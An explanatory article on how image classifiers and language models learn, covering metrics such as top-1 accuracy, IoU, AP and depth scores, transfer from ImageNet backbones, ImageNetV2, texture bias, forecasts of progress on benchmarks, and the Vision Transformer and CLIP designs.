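# Specialised image classifiers and general-purpose language models: how ability transfers between vision and text, and what that means for forecasting

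## What an image classifier and a language model each learn to do

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one category from a list, such as "tabby cat" or "container ship". A language model predicts how a stretch of text continues. Both are neural networks, and engineers train them in much the same way. Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, and people use them for jobs that used to need a dedicated vision program, such as naming what is in a photograph, drawing a box around it, or judging how far away it is.

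### Pictures as numbers, networks as adjustable functions

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford University lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a colour picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high. Each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, which makes 1.44 million numbers. If a camera photographing a cat moves slightly, all the pixels change, even though the cat is the same. Nobody has found a way to write rules for recognising a cat, as one can for sorting a list, so engineers collect examples and train a network on them.

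A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. The simplest kind multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results, once for each class. Li and colleagues work this through for a toy picture of four pixels (56, 231, 24 and 2) and three classes. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a constant of 1.1 added at the end:

$$0.2 \cdot 56 - 0.5 \cdot 231 + 0.1 \cdot 24 + 2.0 \cdot 2 + 1.1 = -96.8$$

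"Dog" and "ship" each have their own weights, and they score 437.9 and 60.75. (The slide gives 61.95 for "ship", which leaves out the constant.) The classifier picks the label with the highest score, which is "dog". If the picture was of a cat, these weights are bad and training has to change them.

A classifier that computes only one weighted sum per class cannot separate some simple patterns, such as two classes that each fill a pair of opposite corners of a square. Practical networks therefore stack many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers (often replacing negative numbers with zero). These networks have millions or billions of weights.

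Training needs a loss function, a formula that gives a single number for how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the examples. An algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The loss has to change smoothly for this to work. Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Foundations of Computer Vision*, draw three boundaries through one small set of points, which misclassify seven, four and none of them. A count of mistakes like this is easy to understand, but it can't guide the nudges because it stays flat and then jumps as the boundary moves, which leaves no slope to follow. That is one reason why the training loss usually differs from the score that people report afterwards. Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Functions and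 Metrics in Deep Learning*, call the reported score a performance metric and note that it is better for comparing models of different design.

### Softmax and the closed list

A classifier for K classes outputs K numbers and picks the class with the largest, as Duke University's *Back-Propagation and Networks for Recognition* sets out. These raw numbers (logits) can be negative or huge. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

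$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials of these scores are about 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which add up to 188.7. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 13.0%, 86.9% and 0.1%. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the first class was correct, the loss is −ln(0.130), or about 2.04. If the network had given that class 90%, the loss would have been about 0.11.

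An image classifier's probabilities always add up to one and cover only the classes that its designers listed before training. A network trained to recognise cats, dogs and ships will therefore divide 100% among those three classes even when it is shown a giraffe. The division may be fairly even, which would hint that something is wrong, or it may put 99% on "dog". To add a giraffe class, an engineer has to collect giraffe photographs and train the network again.

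The best-known closed list belongs to ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a database that in August 2014 held 14,197,122 photographs filed under 21,841 concepts. "ImageNet accuracy" almost always refers to accuracy on a smaller benchmark, which the organisers of an annual competition drew from the database. The benchmark has 1,000 classes, chosen so that none contains another, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The list is odd in that 120 of the classes are breeds of dog. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls the motive for the exact choice of classes "not entirely clear" and notes that practitioners often need a different set of labels.

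Only one label counts as correct for each ImageNet picture, even if the picture shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues mention a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also shows an apple. The competition dealt with this by allowing five guesses per picture (top-5). Top-1 accuracy, the more common figure today, counts only the first guess, so a network that answers "apple" gets no credit. Some of the labels are also wrong, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) discusses.

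### Tokens, transformers and prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. It learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. After "The cat sat on the", the network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next.

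A language model is also a classifier, and its closed list of classes is its vocabulary. It can still name a giraffe when the list has no entry for one, because it adds each predicted token to the text and then predicts again. In this way it can spell out any word, or the coordinates of a box. Its training examples also don't need human labels, since every document already contains its own next tokens, so it can train on far more material than people could annotate by hand.

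Most language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. Its central operation is self-attention. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) explains that this operation computes a relation between every pair of elements in the input and then forms, for each element, a weighted sum over the others. In "the ship left because it was late", the numbers for "it" can take in a large share of the numbers for "ship". A small ordinary network then processes each position separately, and the model repeats both steps in each layer. During training the model receives a whole passage at once, so a mask hides later positions from earlier ones; otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Self-attention works on any data that can be written as a sequence of number lists, and developers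 feed pictures to language models by converting them to that form.

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the text determines the task. After "Translate into French: the cat is asleep", the likely continuation is a French sentence, and after a request for a summary, it is a summary. Developers reinforce this with further training on instructions paired with good answers. The same applies to tasks with pictures. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on ImageNet with a prompt that listed the possible classes, and the model had to assign each photograph to one of them. Anyone can edit that list in a minute, whereas in an ordinary classifier the list is part of the network's last layer. However, a model that generates plain text can give an answer that is not on the list.

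### What the main visual tasks require

Naming what a picture shows is the visual task whose output is easiest to put into words. Other visual tasks require far more output. For example, labelling every pixel in an 800 by 600 picture takes 480,000 answers instead of one.

| Task | Required output | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | One class for the whole picture | Top-1 accuracy |
| Object detection | A box, a class and a confidence for every object | AP |
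| Semantic segmentation | A class for every pixel | mIoU |
| Depth estimation | A distance from the camera for every pixel | δ1, AbsRel |

Classification, detection and segmentation are semantic tasks because the answer depends on what things are. Estimating depth or the direction each surface faces is a geometric task.

Scoring a predicted bounding box starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low. They share 80 × 90 = 7,200 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,200 = 12,800, so the IoU is 7,200 / 12,800, or about 0.56. The predicted box passes if the test requires an IoU of 0.5 and fails if it requires 0.75, even though it looks roughly right to the eye.

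An error of a few pixels lowers intersection over union (IoU) more for a small object than for a large one. Russakovsky and colleagues consider an object of 10 by 10 pixels inside a predicted box of 20 by 20. The box is off by about 5 pixels in each dimension, which is the average error of human annotators, but the IoU is only 100/400, or 0.25. Their competition therefore lowered the required overlap for very small objects.

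Average precision (AP) combines many such judgements into one score. The scorer goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident and marks each as right if it overlaps enough with a true box that no earlier prediction has matched, so duplicates count as errors. Precision is the share of predictions so far that are right. Recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the average precision across the levels of recall. Suppose there are two sheep and the system returns three boxes which, in order of confidence, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the system finds the first sheep and 2/3 when it finds the second, so AP is the average of the two, about 0.83.

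AP50 and AP75 are AP at a required overlap of 50% and 75%. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 2.5 million hand-outlined objects, plain "AP" is the mean over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%, according to *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018). A detector's score depends heavily on which measure is used. On about 1,700 COCO pictures, Ramachandran and colleagues measured the specialised detector DETR at 73.3 for AP50, 63.6 for AP75 and 58.7 for AP.

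Segmentation uses the same ratio, intersection over union (IoU), for regions of any shape. For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that belong to the class in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that belong to it in either. The mean over classes is mIoU. Pixel accuracy is simpler, but it can be high even for a poor system. If a street scene is 95% road and 5% cyclist, a system that labels everything "road" has a pixel accuracy of 95%, but its IoU is 0.95 for road and 0 for cyclist, so its mIoU is 0.475.

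**Distances.** Two depth scores are common, and *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) gives the formulas for both. δ1 is the share of pixels where the predicted and true distances differ by a factor of less than 1.25. For a wall 4 metres away, any prediction between 3.2 and 5 metres counts. The paper also defines a stricter version that allows an error of about 3%. AbsRel is the average, over all pixels, of the absolute error divided by the true distance, and lower is better.

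δ1 and AbsRel can disagree, because a very large error at one pixel counts as only one wrong pixel in δ1 but can dominate the average in AbsRel. *Depth Pro 2* (2026), which presents a specialised depth network, traces most of the network's AbsRel error on one dataset to a few outdoor pixels around bare branches. At those pixels, the laser that supplied the true distances recorded the branch, but the photograph shows sky and the network predicted sky. Some tests rescale the predictions to fit the true distances before scoring them (relative depth), while others require distances in metres (metric depth). Scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

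### Transfer, and two ways to run a test

Carta, in *Finetuning and Domain Adaptation*, defines transfer learning as solving a target task with knowledge from source tasks that the network has already learned, without going back to the source data. Discussions of vision and language apply the word "transfer" to three different claims:

- *Between visual tasks.* A network that has learned to sort ImageNet photographs then needs fewer examples to learn to identify plants, or to outline objects.
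- *From text to vision.* Training on text alone makes a model better at tasks with pictures, or quicker to learn them, once developers connect it to an image input.
- *From vision to text.* Training on pictures makes a model better at tasks with no picture in them.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. A language model's skill at naming photographs, for example, is not enough to establish transfer from text, because the model has usually also trained on a very large number of captioned pictures, which might explain the whole result. To isolate the contribution of text, a researcher has to compare models that differ only in their text training.

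The amount of task-specific training before a test matters just as much. In a fine-tuned test, engineers continue training the model on the benchmark's training examples, such as ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, then score it on pictures they held back. In a zero-shot test, they skip this extra training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the zero-shot procedure for CLIP, a network that estimates how well a picture and a piece of text match. The names of the benchmark's classes serve as the candidate texts, and the best match is the answer. A model in a zero-shot test may have seen cats in its earlier training, but it has not been trained on the benchmark's own cat pictures and the way they are labelled.

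Comparing a zero-shot score with a fine-tuned one therefore favours the fine-tuned model. Ramachandran and colleagues allow for this by reporting ImageNet scores for two dedicated vision networks, Model Soups at 90.9% and, as a zero-shot reference, OpenCLIP at 84.4%. The two differ in more than fine-tuning, so the 6.5-point gap is only a rough guide to how much fine-tuning on ImageNet raises the score.

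Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so a "zero-shot" model may have trained on the test pictures. Ramachandran and colleagues checked for this with photographs that appeared online only after the models' release. The models did well on these, and the researchers found no sign that earlier exposure had distorted the main results.

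## 2012 to 2019: one network for each visual task

A classifier with a separate weight for every pixel has to relearn what a cat's ear looks like for each place the ear might appear. Convolutional networks, the standard design for visual tasks in this period, avoid this by applying the same small filters everywhere in the picture.

### How a convolutional network finds patterns

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. Take a 3 by 3 filter and a tiny grey picture that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

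$$
\text{filter} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{picture} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & 10 & 200 & 200 \\ 10 & 10 & 10 & 200 & 200 \\ 10 & 10 & 10 & 200 & 200 \end{pmatrix}
$$

At the far left, the filter covers three columns of 10s. Each row gives −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, so the total is 0. One pixel further right, each row gives −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, so the total is 570. One more step gives 570 again. The output is 0, 570, 570, and the high numbers mark where the picture turns from dark to bright. If the picture went from bright to dark instead, the filter would give −570 at the boundary, and the non-linear step that follows would replace this with zero.

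The filter uses the same nine weights across the whole picture (27 if it is in colour), so if the cat moves, the same high outputs appear in a different place. Training sets these weights, as in any other network.

Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, and the filters in the next layer run over all of these grids together. A second-layer filter can therefore respond to a corner, where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one. With 3 by 3 filters, each number produced by the second layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels of the original picture, and each number produced by the third depends on 7 by 7. Networks also shrink the grids between some layers, which makes this area grow faster. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in stages to grids of 7 by 7, while the number of grids grows from 64 to 2,048. It then averages each grid to a single number, and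 an ordinary final layer turns these 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores.

### AlexNet and the problem of depth

Convolutional networks were reading handwritten postcodes in 1989, but the best entries in the first years of the ImageNet competition used pattern detectors that engineers had designed by hand. Only the classifier on top of them learned from examples. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in 2012, learned both the detectors and the classifier from the labelled photographs. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that training it took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

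Researchers then tried adding layers, but this could make a network less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained an 18-layer and a 34-layer network on ImageNet. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.94%, and the 34-layer one 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on the pictures it had trained on, so it wasn't simply memorising them. Training for three times as long did not help. In theory, the 34-layer network could have matched the 18-layer one exactly by copying its layers and using the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged. The training algorithm was evidently failing to find even that solution.

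The remedy was a shortcut, or residual connection, that carries a block's input *x* around the block and adds it to the output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here *F* is what the two or three layers in the block compute. To pass *x* on unchanged, training only has to push the weights in *F* towards zero, which is easier than getting several non-linear layers to reproduce their own input. With the simplest shortcuts, which have no weights of their own, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, and He and colleagues went on to train networks with as many as 152 layers. Six such networks of different depths, with their predictions combined, won the 2015 competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%. More depth did not always reduce error. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, a network of 1,202 layers made more errors than one of 110 (7.93% against 6.43%), probably because it was too large for so few pictures.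 Transformers use the same kind of shortcut.

### Reusing a trained network

The layers below the outputs of a network trained on ImageNet are also useful for identifying flowers, since edges, petals and fur look much the same whatever the list of classes. The outputs themselves are of little use for this, as 120 of them are for breeds of dog. Engineers therefore usually replaced the last layer with a new one that had an output for each new class, and continued training on the new labelled pictures. For ResNet-50 and 102 kinds of flower, the new layer has about 209,000 weights, which start out random. The other 23.5 million or so start from their ImageNet values. The engineer can freeze these and train only the new layer (fixed features), or let all the weights change (fine-tuning).

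The recipe also works for tasks other than classification, but the last layer needs a more elaborate replacement. Engineers call the reused part the backbone and the task-specific part the head. When He and colleagues replaced an object detector's older backbone with a 101-layer residual network and kept the rest the same, its average precision (AP) on the COCO benchmark rose from 21.2 to 27.2.

This raises the question of whether a better ImageNet classifier is also a better starting point for other tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other classification datasets covering food, birds, pets, aircraft, textures and scenes. They worked with log-odds, because a point is worth more near the top of the scale: going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the ratio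 of right answers to wrong ones, while going from 50% to 51% raises it by 4%. They then correlated each network's ImageNet score with its average on the 12 datasets:

| How the network learned the new task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy (r) |
|---|---|
| Fixed features, new last layer | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning of all layers | 0.96 |
| Training from scratch, same design | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.99 is nearly a straight line, but it comes from an average over 12 datasets, which smooths out much of the scatter, so it is a weaker guide to how a given network will do on one dataset. The figure for training from scratch combines an r of 0.86 on the larger datasets with an r of only 0.29, not statistically significant, on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training pictures.

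The 0.99 correlation also depended on Kornblith and colleagues retraining all the networks in the same way. With the versions that developers had published, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. A few training settings caused the difference, such as label smoothing, which stops a network from becoming too sure of its answers. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but changed accuracy on the new tasks by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Anyone who chose a backbone by its published ImageNet score could therefore end up with one that did poorly on new tasks.

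On two datasets, ImageNet training barely improved accuracy. One network, Inception v4, reached 92.7% on Stanford Cars when trained from scratch and 93.3% when fine-tuned; on a dataset of aircraft types the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. ImageNet has more pictures of cars (12,455) than Stanford Cars has for training (8,144), but it sorts them into 10 broad classes such as "sports car", whereas Stanford Cars has 196 classes by make, model and year. The gains were probably small because a network learns few distinctions beyond those its labels require. Even where ImageNet training added little accuracy, it saved time. Across the datasets, fine-tuned networks got close to their best results about 17 times faster than networks trained from scratch.

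In 2023, *Battle of the Backbones*, by Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, made a broader comparison of publicly available backbones, using more than 1,500 training runs. The tasks were classification (including satellite pictures and chest X-rays), detection, segmentation and image retrieval (finding pictures similar to a given one). A backbone that ranked high on one task usually ranked high on the others, with rank correlations typically above 0.8. The best overall was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network trained on the larger, 21,000-class version of ImageNet. A backbone whose training included twelve depth datasets was competitive at classification and detection, which is some evidence that ability transfers from a geometric task to semantic ones.

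Goldblum and colleagues attribute the lead of label-trained backbones mainly to their larger training sets. The ranking might change at larger scale, because they left out very large networks and found that transformers gained more from size and data than convolutional networks did. The high correlations between tasks are probably more reliable than the ranking. They extend Kornblith and colleagues' finding beyond classification, but only within vision and only after a head has been trained for each task.

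Labelling images for each task was expensive. The training sets in Kornblith and colleagues' study ranged from 2,040 pictures of flowers to 75,750 of food, and people had to label every picture. Fine-tuning also changes a network's weights, so a company that wanted to identify flowers, find cars and screen X-rays normally ended up with three networks, each able to do only one of those tasks.

### Accuracy on new and altered pictures

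By 2018 researchers had been tuning their networks against the same ImageNet test pictures for years, and the scores might have reflected familiarity with those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test pictures, later known as ImageNetV2. They used the same photo-sharing site, pictures from a similar period and nearly the same instructions to the crowd workers who checked the labels. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

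Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. If tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues could not rule out an equal penalty for every network, but they thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test this, they built other versions of the new test from the same pool of candidates, using the share of crowd workers who had agreed that each picture showed its class. When they kept the pictures with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2 points above the original test instead of 12 below. The choice of pictures therefore moved average accuracy by 14 points, even though the labels were correct in every version.

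Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the new pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new pictures on worker agreement, but they estimated it from only about ten workers per picture, so some of the new pictures had high agreement by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting fair coins from trick coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, some fair coins may land heads each time and look like trick coins. With 40 workers per picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remain unexplained.

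So most of the drop came from harder pictures, not from overfitting. A forecaster can expect the networks to rank in the same order on new pictures, but their accuracy depends heavily on how those pictures were chosen.

Claims that machines had passed human accuracy have the same weakness. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by the team that later built the 152-layer network, reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, just below the 5.1% of a human annotator. The human figure comes from one trained person who labelled 1,500 test pictures, and many of that person's errors came from confusing similar classes or forgetting that a class was on the list. The paper cautions that its result does not show that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

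**Texture and shape.** The usual account of convolutional networks was that early layers find edges, later ones find parts such as wheels, and the last ones recognise whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with altered pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came from the training pictures, not the network's design.

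Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the first half of this. They point out that the altered pictures had elephant skin covering the background as well as the cat, and that people answered by clicking on icons that were outlines of objects. Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. With texture smoothed away, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. Newer training methods raised the same network to 62%, and CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, came closest to the human results.

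Removing information seems a fairer test than making a network choose between two conflicting clues. However, shuffling also creates artificial edges, and some modern training methods alter images in similar ways. On either account, networks of the 2010s relied on small local details much more than people do, and different training reduced that reliance. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite images more on texture.

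### One error curve per benchmark

Besides surveying experts for dates, the obvious way to forecast progress in vision was to plot each year's best benchmark score and extend the curve. For ImageNet, Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning errors up to 2014, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) continues the series to the end of the classification contest in 2017. Both sources give 16.4% for AlexNet's year instead of 15.3%, so the two figures should not be mixed.

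| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Suppose a forecaster in 2014 had extrapolated from the figures for 2012 and 2014. A straight line through them falls by 4.85 points a year, which gives 1.85% for 2015 and less than zero for 2016. A curve that falls by 36% of its value each year does much better, giving 4.3% for 2015 and 1.7% for 2017. This kind of forecast can work quite well for a few years, provided the forecaster picks a sensible shape and people keep working on the benchmark.

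A curve drawn against time does not show why errors fall. Researchers were using more computing power (compute) and more pictures, and were also inventing better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu separated these contributions by fitting a formula to the results of 124 ImageNet models. It gives top-1 accuracy *P* as the product of two terms:

$$P = \sigma(C) \cdot \sigma(D)$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154 \ln(\text{compute})$$

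$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.063 \ln(\text{data})$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula measures compute and data as multiples of what AlexNet used, so for AlexNet both logarithms are zero and the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. With AlexNet's data and the methods of 2012, the formula limits accuracy to 86%, however much compute is added.

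The year is a proxy for better methods, and each additional year adds 0.159 to *C*, as much as multiplying compute by about 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate from many resampled versions of the data that new methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over five years, that interval spans reductions in compute from roughly fivefold to more than 30,000-fold. The effect of new methods on the amount of data needed was small and not statistically significant.

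To divide the credit for progress from an older model to a newer one among year, compute and data, they switched each factor from the old model's value to the new one's, one at a time, and recorded how much each switch improved the predicted accuracy. Each factor's share depends on the order of the switches, so they averaged over all six possible orders.

| From → to | Better methods | More compute | More data |
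|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet → ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

Methods mattered most in the early years, when everyone trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, and compute and data mattered more later. This comparison comes from a fitted formula that assumes methods improve at a constant rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using it far outside the range of their data. Such estimates also depend on the target accuracy. They calculate that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved about every three weeks.

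With such a formula, a forecaster who expected a certain budget in a certain year could predict an ImageNet accuracy. Using Kornblith and colleagues' correlations, the forecaster could also predict which networks would do best on other sets of labelled photographs. Neither method could predict progress in reading or reasoning. Even an ImageNet classifier that made no errors could not produce a sentence, and a fall in its error rate from 6.7% to 2.25% did not indicate when a program would summarise a page or solve an arithmetic problem. Even for another visual task, such as estimating distances, a forecaster needed a separate benchmark that already had several years of scores. The ImageNet curve also gave no date for a single network that could do many of these tasks, because every network on it was built to do one.

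## 2020 to 2023: how images and text came to share one model

At the start of 2020 the leading language models were transformers, while convolutional networks still dominated vision. A transformer could in principle process pictures, but pictures made very long sequences. Self-attention relates every pair of elements, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, about 150 times as many elements as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could process at once, which means more than 20,000 times as many pairs.

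### Pixels and patches as tokens

Image GPT, which OpenAI built in 2020, avoided the problem by using very small pictures. Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, shrank photographs to 32, 48 or 64 pixels a side and replaced each pixel's three colour values with the nearest colour from a palette of 512. A 32 by 32 picture then became 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and GPT-2's code could run on it almost unchanged. The network went through the pixels row by row and learned to predict the next one, without labels. Its design did not specify that the 33rd pixel lies directly below the first, so it had to learn the picture's two-dimensional layout from examples.

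Chen and colleagues used a linear probe to measure what the network had learned about the content of pictures. They froze the network and trained only a new last layer on labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a version with 1.4 billion weights reached 96.3%, against 94% for a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet's labels. CIFAR-10 suited Image GPT because the dataset's pictures are also 32 by 32 pixels. On ImageNet, the largest version, with 6.8 billion weights, reached 72.0%. SimCLR, a convolutional network that also trained without labels, reached 76.5% with about one-eighteenth as many weights.

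The best features for classification came from the middle layers of the network rather than the last ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers build a summary of the whole picture, which the later layers use to predict the next pixel's colour. Versions that predicted pixels better also did better on the probe. A model with a language model's design and training task could therefore learn what pictures show, but photographs of normal size required too much computation.

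Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, kept the resolution and made each token cover more of the picture. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a picture of height *H* and width *W* into square patches, *P* pixels on each side. For a 224-pixel picture and 16-pixel patches, the number of tokens is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196$$

Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A trained matrix converts them into a list of the length the transformer uses, 1,024 in the Large version. The network then adds another learned list that depends on the patch's position, since self-attention alone ignores order. One extra token, which belongs to no patch, gathers information from the others as it passes through the layers, and the network computes the class scores from its final state.

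ViT lacks most of a convolutional network's built-in focus on small neighbourhoods, and it did worse when training data was limited. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, it was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. ViT did better than ResNets when Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained both designs on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 303 million labelled pictures, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The best ViT reached 88.55% accuracy, against 87.54% for a large ResNet. Across five datasets, ViTs needed about a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy.

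They also trained on parts of JFT-300M to find how much data a ViT needed to outperform a ResNet. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. Training had evidently taught the ViT some of the spatial relationships that its design left out. The learned position lists were more alike for patches that were close together or shared a row or column, and parts of the early layers combined information mostly from nearby patches, as small filters do. Other parts of the same layers drew on most of the picture, which a small filter cannot do.

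Vision-specific design therefore seems to substitute for data, and its value falls as datasets grow. The same architecture could now serve both text and images, but ViT still learned from labelled images and chose from a fixed list of categories.

### CLIP: captions in place of labels

OpenAI trained CLIP, published in 2021, on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, OpenAI searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

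The team first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words were in the caption, regardless of order. The exact wording is hard to predict because the text next to a photograph of a dog might give its breed, its name or a remark about the beach. The team then switched to the easier task of picking which of many captions belongs to a picture, which made learning another four times as efficient.

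CLIP consists of two networks trained together. The image encoder, a ResNet or a Vision Transformer, turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The text encoder, a transformer, turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP rescales each vector to a length of 1, multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

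Each training step uses a batch of *N* pictures with their *N* captions. Write $S_{ij}$ for the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and *s* for a scale factor that the network also learns. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s S_{ij}}} + \ln\frac{e^{s S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s S_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is a softmax over all the captions for one picture, and the second is a softmax over all the pictures for one caption. Both terms are the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary classifiers, except that the classes are the captions or pictures in the batch, which change at every step. The loss is called contrastive because minimising it raises the similarity of true pairs relative to mismatched ones. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a network that guessed at random would have a loss of ln(32,768), or about 10.4.

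Suppose a photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 with the captions "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a ship". With a scale of 100, the scores are 30, 25 and 20. The probability of the first caption is

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}+e^{20}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5}+e^{-10}} \approx 0.993$$

or 99.3%. The dog gets about 0.7% and the ship almost nothing. Without the scale factor, the three probabilities would be 35.0%, 33.3% and 31.7%. Cosine similarities can't exceed 1, so the softmax needs the scale to produce confident answers. The OpenAI team capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

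Classification works in the same way, with one sentence per class. The text encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and these lists serve as the weights in an ordinary classifier's last layer would, but they come from text instead of labelled pictures. To add a giraffe class, an engineer adds the sentence "a photo of a giraffe".

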